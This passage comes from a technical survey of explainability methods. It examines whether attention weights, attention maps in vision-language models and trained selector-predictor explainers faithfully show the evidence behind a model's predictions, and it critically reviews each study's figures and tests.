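where $f(x_j)$ is the vector that position $j$ contributes after the head's learned transformations. A large weight on a vector of nearly zero length adds almost nothing. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measure the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, instead of the weight alone.

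They applied both measures to BERT's 144 attention heads on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT inserts a separator token between paragraphs, and earlier researchers had found that it receives very large weights, although changing those weights hardly affects BERT's predictions. The vector lengths explain why, because large weights on the separator tended to multiply short vectors, so the token contributed little. The separator is a sink token, a position that receives large attention weights without supplying the information the model needs. The rank correlation between the weight and the length of $f(x)$ was −0.69 for the separator, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

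BERT also limits the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors rather than smaller attention weights. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but rarity had almost no correlation with attention weight (0.06).

Kobayashi and colleagues used each measure to match English words with their German sources in a German-to-English translation model, and compared the results with matches made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% for the weights and 25.0% for the lengths. Both figures pair the attention with the English word the model has just read, because the heads in that layer attend to that word's German source rather than to the source of the word the model is about to produce. Pairing the attention with the next word instead gave error rates of at least 41.4% in every layer. A heat map can therefore mislead a reader who assigns the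 weights to the wrong output word.

Using vector length describes one attention step more accurately, but it does not measure the effect on the final answer. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel when the head adds them. Each word's state also already contains information from other words, as in the BiLSTM.

### Words that count against the answer

Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot distinguish a word that supports the prediction from one that opposes it. For example, a restaurant review might praise the "good service" but call the food "horrible garbage." A classifier that labels the review negative may attend strongly to both phrases, and a reader of the heat map could mistake "good service" for a reason for that label.

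Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often an explanation score has the wrong sign. For each input, they removed the part with the largest absolute score and recorded the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction. Removing a part with a positive score should lower confidence, and removing one with a negative score should raise it. A violation occurs when confidence moves the other way. To reduce the effect of any one removal method, they averaged over three: deleting the word, replacing it with a mask token and setting its attention weight to zero.

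These are the violation rates, in percent, for two text datasets. The middle rows keep only part of the information in the gradient.

| Score | Yelp reviews | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31 | 28 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16 | 18 |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15 | 7 |
| Attention × gradient | 2 | 3 |

In nearly a third of the texts, the most attended word counted against the model's prediction. Across all of Liu and colleagues' networks with a single attention layer, including some that answer questions about images, the violation rate was 30.9% for raw attention, 24.4% for attention multiplied by vector length and 9.5% for integrated gradients, compared with 42.5% for random scores. Multiplying by vector length cannot solve the problem because lengths, like attention weights, are never negative.

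Removal tests usually miss these errors. Liu and colleagues grouped inputs by their level of violation and found that measures such as sufficiency and comprehensiveness hardly differed between groups. Those measures remove many words together, so they can miss a single top-ranked word that opposes the prediction.

The violation test examines only the top-scoring part and counts a tiny rise in confidence the same as a large one, so a redundant word can produce a violation almost by chance. It also favours attention multiplied by gradient, because that product is a linear estimate of the effect of setting a weight to zero, which is one of the three kinds of removal. This advantage is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 2% against 31%, but it makes the lowest rates less impressive. When Liu and colleagues added more layers to their text classifiers, nearly all methods had more violations.

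### Why not use another method?

Bastings and Filippova see no reason to start from attention if the aim is to find the words that mattered most to a prediction. Gradients, LRP and occlusion are designed for that purpose, and they cover the whole computation instead of one step in it. Convenience is not a strong argument for attention either, because computing a gradient takes only one line of code. Researchers often judge attention by whether it agrees with gradients, and Bastings and Filippova wonder why those researchers do not use the gradients directly.

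They assume that the user is a developer who needs a faithful account of the model. Attention may be useful for other users and goals. They cite an experiment in which attention trained on human annotations helped people finish a task faster, and they think attention's role inside a network is worth studying for its own sake.

The argument shows that attention is the wrong kind of quantity for this purpose, but it doesn't show that the alternatives are accurate. Bastings and Filippova point out that some of the alternatives are unreliable, and that a list of word scores can hardly explain a deep network in full. Experiments by Serrano and Smith and by Liu and colleagues support Bastings and Filippova's preference more directly, since gradient information improved the rankings in both.

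In *Is Attention Explanation?*, Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) categorized the many papers that followed the first ones. Some researchers added evidence against attention as an explanation. One team traced the problem to hidden states that are too similar, as in the $s = (2, 2, 2)$ case above, and found that much of the attention often went to punctuation. Others looked for further causes. For example, if every document contains the same meaningless tokens, a network may learn to use some of them as signals for a class, and attention will highlight them.

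A third position is that the answer depends on the task. According to one study that Bibal and colleagues review, attention works like a simple gate when a model reads a single text, and its weights do not explain the model's reasoning. Bastings and Filippova note that making all the attention weights equal substantially harms a translation model, while replacing them with random ones barely affects a text classifier. The negative results for classifiers may therefore not apply to tasks where the model depends on attention.

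Bibal and colleagues also separate explanations of one decision from explanations of a model as a whole. In BERT and GPT-2, particular heads regularly connect verbs with their objects or attend to certain parts of speech. This is evidence of what those heads do in general, but it does not show which words led to a given answer. Other papers criticise the tests, ask people to judge the weights, or redesign the training to make attention more faithful. One redesign makes the hidden states more diverse, so that removing highly weighted states changes the decision more easily. One study found that making the weights sparse, so that only a few words receive any, generally lowered their agreement with other methods.

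### Large language models

The figures from 2019 do not apply to large language models, which have a different architecture. In a Transformer, unlike a BiLSTM, information can pass between words only through attention, so the weights as a whole matter more. But a Transformer has many heads in many layers, and each layer mixes the states again, so no single set of weights shows which words the model relied on. Combining the layers does not clearly help, since attention rollout, which does this, matched leave-one-out poorly in the tests by You, Zeng and colleagues.

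Language models sometimes use a word they have been told not to use. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports how much attention a model paid to each part of such an instruction when it had to avoid the word. Where the pressure to produce the word was strongest, its mention in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. "Do not" received 0.006 in either case. No one could have predicted from these averages alone whether the model would obey. However, they cover all the heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in a few heads that control the behaviour.

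In Huang and Chan's corrected removal tests on Llama, the results for attention were hard to tell apart from those for established gradient methods. The preference for gradients therefore has weaker support in large language models than in the classifiers of 2019. The reasons for doubting an attention heat map still apply, because each state in these models mixes information from several words, the vectors differ in length and the weights have no sign.

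## Do attention maps show where a vision-language model found its answer?

In a vision-language model, an encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector. These vectors join the words of the question in the language model's input sequence. The model then writes its answer one token at a time. Before each token, the last position in the sequence attends to every patch and every earlier word, giving each a weight. Overlaying the patch weights on the picture produces an attention map, which seems to show which parts of the picture the model was using.

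The usual map averages over the attention heads in a layer. If $a_j^{(h)}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to patch $j$, the map's value there is

$$m_j = \frac{\sum_h a_j^{(h)}}{\sum_k \sum_h a_k^{(h)}}$$

where $k$ runs over all the patches. If the answer has several tokens, the map usually averages over those too.

The division makes the values sum to one but hides how much attention the picture received. A layer that gives the picture 90% of its attention can produce the same map as one that gives it 5%. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, measured the attention per token in LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, and found that image patches received less than words throughout the network. A striking map may therefore represent only a small part of a layer's attention.

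### Sinks, layers and heads

Some image patches act as sink tokens, like the separator in BERT. According to *AnswerMap*, Kang and colleagues found in 2025 that much of the attention in vision-language models falls on patches that are irrelevant to the text. If the same empty patch of sky is the brightest point on the map for every question, that point can't show where the model found any particular answer.

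A calculation from Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, shows how a patch can receive a lot of attention without supporting the answer. They estimate what would happen to a word's score if a head could no longer attend to a set of patches $R$. Blocking those patches shifts their attention to the remaining positions, because the weights must still sum to one. If $g_j$ is the gradient of the word's score with respect to the weight $a_j$, and $\bar g = \sum_k a_k g_k$ is the average gradient over all positions, the score falls by about

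$$\Delta(R) \approx \frac{\sum_{j \in R} a_j\,(g_j - \bar g)}{1 - \sum_{j \in R} a_j}$$

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.6 to a patch of sky, 0.2 to a patch showing a truck and 0.2 to a word of the question, with gradients of 1, 4 and 1. The average gradient, weighted by attention, is 1.6. Blocking the truck lowers the answer's score by 0.2 × (4 − 1.6) / 0.8 = 0.6. Blocking the sky changes the score by −0.6 × (1 − 1.6) / 0.4 = +0.9. The attention map would show the sky three times as bright as the truck, although attending to the sky lowers the answer's score.

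Wahba and colleagues use this estimate to decide which heads to include in a map. Their method kept 71 of LLaVA-1.5's 1,024 heads to explain the word "sheep" in one caption. It then builds the map from the positive gradients of those heads, not from their attention weights. In deletion and insertion tests on six models, it scored better than plain attention in 47 of 48 comparisons. But the gain was often small for answers to questions. The deletion score, for which higher is better in their version of the test, rose from 0.80 to 0.92 on Qwen3-VL-8B and from 1.09 to 1.11 on GLM-4.6V, and fell from 0.71 to 0.70 on LLaVA-OneVision-2.

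How well an attention map locates the answer also depends on the layer. In examples from Liu, Chen and colleagues, the first layer spread its attention almost evenly over the picture, while layers 16 to 26 concentrated on small areas that usually contained the answer. They measured how often a patch inside an area that people had marked as evidence scored higher than a patch outside it, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the figure was 59.4% for the first half of the layers and 79.5% for the second half. Their method reached 85.2% by using only the best tenth of the layers, selected using about 100 annotated pictures. This selection favours layers whose maps look right to people, so the higher score does not show that those layers matter more to the answer.

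Users must also choose which word to explain. When a model wrote "a horse", the map that Wahba and colleagues computed for "a" already highlighted the horse. The model may gather visual information for a noun before writing it, so a map for the noun alone could miss part of the process.

### A map made by asking about strips

*AnswerMap*, which proposes a method of the same name, avoids these choices by treating the model as a black box. The method cuts a picture into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips. It shows each strip to the model by itself and asks whether the thing named in the query is present. If $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the model's scores for the two answers, the strip gets

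$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

The value of each cell in the 8 × 8 map is the product of the values for its row and its column:

$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\, p_j^{\text{col}}$$

In a grid with two rows and two columns, a truck in the top left corner might give row values of 0.9 and 0.1 and column values of 0.8 and 0.2. Multiplying these gives cell values of 0.72, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02, with the highest value on the truck. If there are trucks in two opposite corners, every row and column may get 0.9. All four cells are then 0.81, including the two without a truck. This is the method's main weakness, which *AnswerMap* acknowledges.

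The method needs 16 runs of the model, compared with 65 for occlusion on the same grid. It tests whether part of the picture is enough for the model to recognise the thing in the query, whereas occlusion tests whether that part is necessary.

To compare the maps, the experimenters covered the parts of the image under each map's 8 highest-scoring cells, out of 64, with grey squares and repeated the question. They used only questions that the model, Qwen3-VL-4B, had answered correctly. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed on TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, and GQA, which asks about objects and their relations.

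| Map | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Occlusion | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Attention, last layer | 18.3 | 4.2 |
| Attention rollout | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Random region | 8.2 | 4.5 |

On TextVQA, attention from a single layer located the needed evidence about twice as well as chance, while rollout did hardly better than chance. On GQA, all three maps made from attention weights alone did slightly worse than a random region. Gradient-weighted attention did much better on both datasets. The attention weights therefore contain useful information, but extracting it requires knowing which weights affect the answer.

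AnswerMap's lead over occlusion is less convincing. On TextVQA with three other models, including a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, the lead was only 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points. With a few hundred questions per model, a lead that small could easily be due to chance. The main advantage of the strips is that they need less computation.

The same test has also been run on POPE, a set of questions about whether a named object is in a picture. Qwen3-VL-4B said yes 4,006 times, and 223 of these answers were false. Hiding the region that AnswerMap highlighted reversed 41.0% of the true answers and 69.5% of the false ones, while hiding a random region reversed 1.4% of the true answers and 11.2% of the false ones. This suggests that most of the false answers depended on a particular part of the picture, perhaps something that resembled the missing object. *AnswerMap* instead describes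 a false claim as "anchored nowhere", because the maps for false claims had lower peaks.

### Is the model's own pointing a fair check?

*AnswerMap*'s other test compares each map with the model's own point. The score is the probability that the cell containing the point ranks above a random cell, so chance is 0.5. On Qwen3-VL-4B and a standard set of object descriptions, AnswerMap scored 0.824, gradient-weighted attention 0.656, occlusion 0.649 and the best attention layer 0.380. That last score is below chance, which means that attention tended to rank the object below the rest of the picture. This can happen if attention concentrates on sink patches in the background.

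This does not hold for every model. On the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, attention scored 0.634, almost as high as occlusion on the smaller version. On the smaller version, the last layer scored 0.464, higher than the 0.380 of the "best" layer. The experimenters seem to have selected that layer by how well the coordinates of the map's weighted centre correlated with those of the model's point. That correlation was 0.224 for the selected layer and −0.036 for the last one. The score of 0.380 therefore does not show that every attention layer does worse than chance.

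The methods also rank differently by correlation. Gradient-weighted attention had a correlation of 0.706, compared with 0.665 for AnswerMap with its standard grid. A version of AnswerMap that combines 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 grids reached 0.711. By this measure, asking the model about strips has little or no advantage over gradient-weighted attention.

A more basic problem is that AnswerMap and the reference point come from asking the model nearly the same question. The strips test whether the model recognises an object in part of a picture, and the point marks where the model locates it. If a model recognises trucks well, its map and point will usually agree, whatever evidence it used to answer another question about the picture. A separate truck detector would also score well.

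The comparison is only partly circular, because the model receives each strip without its location in the picture and can produce the right location only by recognising something in the right strips. The match fell to 0.475 when the experimenters computed the map from a different picture, and to a similar level with a blank one. But a truck detector would also pass both controls. Although the test fairly checks where the model recognises an object, it is a poor way to decide whether AnswerMap or attention better shows the evidence for an answer. Hiding the regions is a better comparison, because it does not use the locations the model points to.

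Pointing can also be less accurate than the map. Lingshu-7B, a medical model, placed its point inside the right region in 46.7% of cases, partly because 30% of its replies did not contain a usable point. The weighted centre of its AnswerMap was inside the region in 57.7% of cases. Judging the map against the model's point would therefore have penalised the map, even though it was more accurate. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the point was more accurate, at 94.5% compared with 67.5% for the map.

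For TextVQA, the method puts the whole question into the template, so the model has to judge whether a strip contains, say, "what number is on the truck?" The map depends on how the model interprets this odd request. The removal results are good evidence that the model usually finds the right strips, but the map comes from a different calculation than the answer did.

### When the text can replace the picture

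In *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) argue that removing parts of a picture can be an unfair test of a map. For the question "Is there a tennis racket?", they treated the box that people drew around the racket as a perfect explanation and removed parts of the picture in the order it gave. The model's confidence in its answer hardly changed, so even this box got a poor deletion score. They attribute the poor score to the model's ability to answer from the text.

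This argument assumes that the box marks the evidence the model used. If the model answers yes to this question whatever the picture shows, the racket is not evidence it used, and the flat curve is correct. If the model could answer from either the racket or the text, the racket is sufficient but not necessary, so deletion misses it. A box drawn by a person doesn't show which case applies. In MedGround-Bench, most correct answers about marked findings failed tests of whether the model depended on those findings.

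*AnswerMap* tested which answers needed the picture by greying out the whole picture, keeping the question, and noting which answers stayed the same. Hiding only the region that AnswerMap highlighted changed 57.4% of the TextVQA answers that needed the picture. It also changed 22.0% of the answers that the model could give without the picture, while hiding a random region changed only 2.4% of these. The model must have responded to the picture in at least some of these cases, so being able to answer without a picture does not prove that a model ignores the picture when it is there.

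Ky and colleagues propose a score for how the picture and the text work together. Let $f(I, T)$ be the model's probability of its answer, given image $I$ and text $T$. Let $I_k$ and $T_k$ be the share $k$ of patches and words that a map ranks highest. The deletion half of the score is

$$s_{\text{del}}(k) = f(I \setminus I_k,\, T \setminus T_k) - f(I \setminus I_k,\, T) - f(I,\, T \setminus T_k) + f(I, T)$$

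The insertion half starts from a blurred picture $I_\emptyset$ and a blanked-out question $T_\emptyset$, and adds the highest-ranked parts:

$$s_{\text{ins}}(k) = f(I_k, T_k) - f(I_k, T_\emptyset) - f(I_\emptyset, T_k) + f(I_\emptyset, T_\emptyset)$$

Here $f(I_k, T_k)$ is the model's output when it sees only those parts. The final score is the average of the areas under the two curves. It is zero if the picture and the text have separate effects that simply add up. For example, a patch adds nothing to the score if it makes "yes" more likely by the same amount whatever the user asks.

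We can apply the formula to four simple models, each using one patch, one word or both. We assume that the map ranks this evidence first and that every model has zero confidence when both the picture and the question are removed.

| How the model answers | Confidence lost without the patch | Interaction score |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both the patch and the word | 1 | 1 |
| Needs the word, and is 60% confident without the patch | 0.4 | 0.4 |
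| Needs only one of the two, and either will do | 0 | −1 |
| Uses only the word | 0 | 0 |

In the third case, the deletion half is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, and the insertion half is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A map that ranked the evidence last would score about 0. The interaction score therefore ranks the worst map above the best one in the same case that Ky and colleagues use to criticise deletion. The second case is probably more typical, because a model can rarely answer without the question. There, the interaction score equals the loss of confidence under ordinary deletion, so like deletion it becomes less informative as the model gets better at guessing from the text.

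Ky and colleagues support their argument by ranking nine methods, including random scores, first by removing and restoring patches and then by removing and restoring words. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.06, which they call an evaluation collapse. But a method may rank patches well and words poorly, so the two rankings could disagree even if both tests work perfectly.

They also checked their score against the Shapley interaction index, which extends the Shapley value to pairs of features. To make the index computable, they grouped the patches and words into eight players. The rank correlation between the score and the index was 0.92, and the score took 11 seconds per question, compared with 281 for the index. This is good evidence that the score approximates the index. But the index measures interaction, and a map can be faithful to a model that uses little interaction.

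### Why rollout does well in one study and badly in another

Ky and colleagues tested three models on three sets of questions chosen because they are hard to answer from text alone. AttnLRP had the highest average interaction score at 0.102, followed by rollout at 0.101 and gradient-weighted rollout at 0.099. TAM and LLaVA-CAM, two methods designed for vision-language models, each scored 0.081, compared with 0.073 for random scores.

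The gap between the best method and random scores is statistically significant but small. It is 0.029, less than a quarter of the typical spread between questions, which was about 0.13 for AttnLRP. Random scores do fairly well because the test eventually removes the entire picture and question for every map, at which point the formula gives the same value for all of them, and because the values at earlier steps also depend heavily on the model and the question.

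Rollout's second place seems to contradict *AnswerMap*, where rollout's top region was hardly more important than a random one. The scores that Ky and colleagues computed from patches alone help to explain the difference. Each is the insertion score minus the deletion score on MMStar, one of their three collections, so higher is better.

| Map | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.5 | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|
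| Rollout | −0.002 | 0.150 | 0.212 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.005 | 0.106 | 0.159 |
| AttnLRP | −0.002 | 0.020 | 0.068 |
| TAM | 0.000 | −0.051 | 0.067 |
| Random | 0.003 | 0.003 | −0.005 |

Rollout did well on LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL even without the interaction formula. On Qwen2.5-VL, which belongs to the same family as the model in *AnswerMap*, no method was clearly better than random scores, so the two studies do not contradict each other about Qwen models. Every method scored near zero on Qwen2.5-VL, which is surprising for questions that should require the picture, so the test may not have worked properly on that model.

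The tasks and measures differ too. Reading a number in a TextVQA photograph requires fine detail from a small area. Rollout's maps are blurry, so hiding the eighth of the image they rank highest may miss the number. Most questions in the Ky benchmark ask for a yes or no or one of several options, and the score depends on the ranking of all the patches, not only the top ones. Ky and colleagues also blur the patches they remove, whereas *AnswerMap* replaces them with grey in the table. This difference probably matters less, because using blur instead of grey hardly changed the TextVQA results.

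AttnLRP's first place is even weaker evidence about pictures. It scored close to zero from patches alone on LLaVA-1.5, but between 0.32 and 0.37 from words alone on all three collections, so much of its interaction score probably came from how it ranked the words. Ky and colleagues also had to leave the γ-rule out of the image encoder because it caused numerical errors. In earlier tests, most of AttnLRP's success on an image transformer came from that rule.

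### Finding the region, needing it and answering correctly

When a heat map highlights the right object, people often conclude that the model found the relevant region, used it and probably answered correctly. Attention supports some of these conclusions better than others.

There is fairly good evidence that attention maps can show the relevant region, at least in well-chosen layers. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that the later layers of several models gave more attention to the marked evidence than to the rest of the picture, even when the models answered wrongly, a pattern they call "seeing but not believing". *AnswerMap*'s low scores for attention are compatible with this finding because they come from a different model, different layers and a different kind of reference location.

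However, a model can attend to a region without using it. When attention covers the right number but the answer is wrong, the model may have read the number correctly and then not used it. It may have misread the number, in which case the wrong answer still depends on that region. Or the large attention weight may have multiplied a short vector that contributed little. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases in which attention covered the right part of a picture but the model's text gave that part the wrong attribute. It interprets these as explanations invented after the fact, but misreading would produce the same maps. Hiding the region and checking whether the wrong answer changes would help to separate these possibilities.

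Liu, Chen and colleagues instead made the region more prominent by darkening the parts of the picture that received little attention, then repeated the question. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 73.4% to 78.4% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 69.3% to 75.3% on the largest Gemma model. So the attended regions contain information that these models can use better when it stands out. The largest gain, from 38.5% to 49.6%, was on a LLaVA model, but its mask came from Qwen2.5-VL's attention because extracting LLaVA's own attention caused memory problems. This gain is therefore evidence that Qwen2.5-VL had found the useful region, but it doesn't show whether LLaVA had.

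Testing whether the model needs a region requires hiding that region and seeing whether the answers change. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) hid the 30% of patches with the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points on LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 on PaliGemma, and they concluded that attention is causally necessary. But they report no comparison with hiding a random 30% of patches. In *AnswerMap*, hiding a random eighth of the picture changed 8.2% of correct TextVQA answers. The models and questions were different, but this result suggests that much of the fall could come from hiding almost a third of the picture, regardless of which patches were hidden.

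*Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Its system adds a small attention module, the visual grounder, to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. When the model writes a statement that needs checking, the grounder uses that statement to attend to the picture and returns 32 vectors, which the model receives before it continues reasoning. The system answered 83.8% of questions correctly on V* Bench, which tests fine visual detail. Hiding the regions that the grounder attended to most lowered accuracy by 47.3 points, to 36.5%, while hiding the same number of random regions lowered it by only 6.1 points.

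This is strong evidence that the system needed those regions. It is weaker evidence that the grounder's attention shows how the system used them, because the language model also receives the whole picture directly. Hiding a small object hides it from both the grounder and the language model. Hiding regions picked by a separate detector that reliably found the object would lower accuracy by a similar amount. A more specific test would hide the region from the grounder alone.

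Training also pushed the grounder's attention towards a map from another network. For a correct answer, the reward was

$$r = 1 + 0.1\, \exp\!\big(-D_{\text{KL}}(A_{\text{other}} \,\|\, A_{\text{grounder}})\big)$$

and for a wrong answer it was 0. Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the distance between the two attention maps, and the other map comes from a frozen model that matches pictures with text. A correct answer therefore earned up to 1.1 if the maps agreed and close to 1 if they were very different. The grounder had a reason to highlight whatever the other model would highlight, even if a different region would have been just as useful for the answer. Without this extra reward, accuracy on V* Bench was 82.6%, only slightly lower, so repeating the masking test on that version would show how much the result depends on it.

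Averages from removal tests can hide differences between questions. *AnswerMap* cites a 2026 study by Song and colleagues, who found that the faithfulness of visual attention varies across inputs and that often no single attended region is necessary. Redundant evidence, like the two boats in one photograph, would produce the second result.

Attention does worst as a sign that the answer is correct. Mann and colleagues measured how sharply attention was focused, using two statistics. One was the entropy of the map,

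$$H = -\sum_j m_j \log m_j$$

which is zero when all the attention is on one patch and largest when it is spread evenly. The other was the number of separate bright areas beyond the first. Across 3,090 examples, the correlation with correctness was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the number of areas, with 95% confidence intervals that exclude anything larger than about 0.05 in either direction. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) reports matching figures for the same three models, so it is probably another account of the same experiments and not an independent confirmation.

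Neither statistic measures whether the attention is in the right place. The entropy is zero whether all the attention falls on the object in question or on a sink patch in the corner. The result rules out sharpness as a sign of a correct answer in these models, but it doesn't test whether attention to the relevant region is one. The full attention maps do contain some information about correctness. A classifier trained on the maps from all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 ranked a correct answer above a wrong one with probability 0.725, compared with 0.50 for the sharpness statistics. A classifier that used the model's internal vectors instead reached 0.956.

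Individual cases show why the sharpness of an attention map doesn't reliably indicate whether an answer is correct. Attention formed a single tight spot on the relevant object in about 15% of the 100 wrong LLaVA answers that Mann and colleagues examined. It was scattered in about 22% of correct answers, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy. For those questions, a scattered map may well reflect the evidence the model used.

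Even a perfect correlation with correctness would not make a map faithful, because a faithful map must also show the evidence behind wrong answers. For a picture of three baseball players, LLaVA's attention formed three separate spots, but the model answered "four" with a probability of 92%. The map may correctly show which parts of the picture the model used, but it doesn't explain why the model answered "four".

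## Can an explainer that is trained to explain be trusted?

A learned explainer is a model, or part of a model, that learns to choose or score the evidence for a prediction. After training, it can often produce a map in a single pass, which is much faster than covering the input piece by piece. But training improves only the score the developers chose, so the maps will be faithful only if that score rewards faithfulness. For example, Zhu and colleagues gave their visual grounder, a kind of learned explainer, a small reward for matching another network's map, whether or not this made its attention more faithful.

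### Four designs

In one design, a selector receives the whole input and reveals a few parts of it, and a predictor receives only those parts and gives the answer. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola trained two such networks together on text in 2016. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write the general objective as

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid m(x, s)) - \lambda R(s)\big]$$

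Here $s$ records which parts the selector reveals, $m(x, s)$ is the input with all other parts masked, and $q(y \mid m(x,s))$ is the probability the predictor assigns to the correct label $y$. The penalty $R(s)$ grows with the number of revealed parts. The predictor receives only the revealed parts, which seems to guarantee that the explanation is faithful.

L2X, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, can explain a model that is already finished. It sets a limit $k$ on the number of revealed parts instead of a penalty:

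$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid m(x, s))\big] \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ parts revealed}$$

When the method is used to explain a fixed model, $y$ is that model's output instead of the correct label. However, the fixed model never receives the masked input. A new predictor, trained together with the selector, receives it instead.

Attention supervision changes the model itself. If $H$ is the model's map and $M$ is the region that people have marked, training minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty for the mismatch $D$ between them:

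$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D(H, M)$$

Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Explanations*, built a model that answers a question about a picture, points to the evidence and justifies the answer in a sentence. It learns the sentences from explanations that people wrote. If $w_1, w_2, \dots$ are the words of such an explanation, $x$ the picture, $Q$ the question and $\hat y$ the model's answer, the part that writes the explanation learns to maximise

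$$\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, x, Q, \hat y)$$

Before writing, the model computes attention weights over a 14 × 14 grid of the picture, and these weights are the pointing map. The training data contain no marked regions, so the model learns to point to the parts of the picture that help it predict people's words. When asked whether a meal was healthy, it answered no, mentioned a hot dog and pointed to the hot dog.

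### Pointing after the answer

To score the pointing, Park and colleagues showed online workers a picture, a question and its answer, and asked them to outline whatever most prominently justified the answer. They collected three outlines per picture and compared them with the model's map by rank correlation, as Das and colleagues had done, and by the earth mover's distance. This distance treats each map as a pile of sand and measures the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, so pointing just beside the hot dog gives a smaller distance than pointing to the far side of the table. Park and colleagues report that training on written explanations brought the maps closer to the outlines.

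These scores measure plausibility, because the workers knew the answer but not how the model had reached it. The model also computes the pointing map after answering, so the map has no effect on the answer. Suppose the answering part outputs "no" for every question about healthy meals because that was the usual answer in its training data. The explaining part receives this answer and the picture, marks the hot dog and gets a perfect score.

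The answering part has its own attention map, which feeds into the answer. The pointing map comes from a later step and shows, at best, where the sentence got its visual information. To check faithfulness, one would hide the hot dog and run the answering part again.

### An answer hidden in the choice

When a selector and a predictor train together, the selection affects the answer, but it may do so in a way that no reader of the map would expect. For example, suppose a selector may reveal only one pixel of each image in a collection of handwritten 0s and 1s. It reveals the top-left pixel for every 0 and the top-right pixel for every 1. Both corners are black in every image, so the pixel's colour carries no information about the digit. But masked pixels have a special value, so the predictor can detect which corner is visible. It learns that top left means 0 and top right means 1, and it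 is always right. The map shows only an empty corner because the selector has already classified the digit and encoded the result in its choice of pixel.

Jethani and colleagues prove that the objective favours such codes. If the input fully determines the label and has at least as many parts as there are classes, the best solution under a penalty on revealed parts never reveals more than one part. A code already lets the predictor identify the right class with certainty, so revealing more parts would only increase the penalty. MNIST images have 784 pixels, far more than a code for ten digits requires. If the label is uncertain, the selector can also use combinations of pixels to convey probabilities.

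To detect these codes, Jethani and colleagues train a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on inputs with random masks that keep each part half of the time:

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\, \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log q_{\text{eval}}(y \mid m(x, r))\big]$$

The random mask $r$ does not depend on the picture, so EVAL-X cannot learn to predict the label from the mask's position. ROAR's retrained networks could learn to do this, because their masks come from the explanations.

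They also propose a selector called REAL-X, whose predictor learns from random masks in the same way. BASE-X is a control that uses REAL-X's optimisation method but trains its selector and predictor jointly, as an earlier method called INVASE does. The table gives their accuracy on MNIST, in percent. A network given whole pictures reached 97.8%, and guessing would give about 10%.

| Selector | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
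|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

L2X's single pixel was almost useless to a predictor that hadn't learned the code. This is an extreme case, because Jethani and colleagues chose the setting for each method that revealed the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of the full network's. But the problem also occurred when the task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones on chest X-rays. Given L2X's selections, its own predictor was right 75.0% of the time and EVAL-X was right 54.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

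REAL-X is trained on nearly the same score that the last column reports, because its predictor and EVAL-X learn the same task from the same data. Its high score there is therefore less impressive than it looks. Two radiologists compared the selections on 50 X-rays and gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08 out of 4, ahead of BASE-X at 2.29. They judged whether the visible parts were enough for a diagnosis, so their ranking, too, measures plausibility.

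A simulation with 11 input features is a better check. The sign of the eleventh feature decides which of the others determine the label, so a complete explanation must always include it. Across three versions, REAL-X selected this feature in every case, L2X in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%. Jethani and colleagues expect the same problem in medicine. For a patient with chest pain, a blood test for heart damage may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. A jointly trained selector can show the scan and leave out the blood test that made it relevant.

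### Can a separate predictor catch every code?

EVAL-X did not clearly reveal this omission. In the first simulation, L2X left out the eleventh feature three times out of four, yet EVAL-X's accuracy was almost the same with L2X's selections (68.4%) as with REAL-X's (68.6%). The scores for how well EVAL-X ranked the cases were somewhat further apart, at 0.742 with L2X's selections and 0.774 with REAL-X's.

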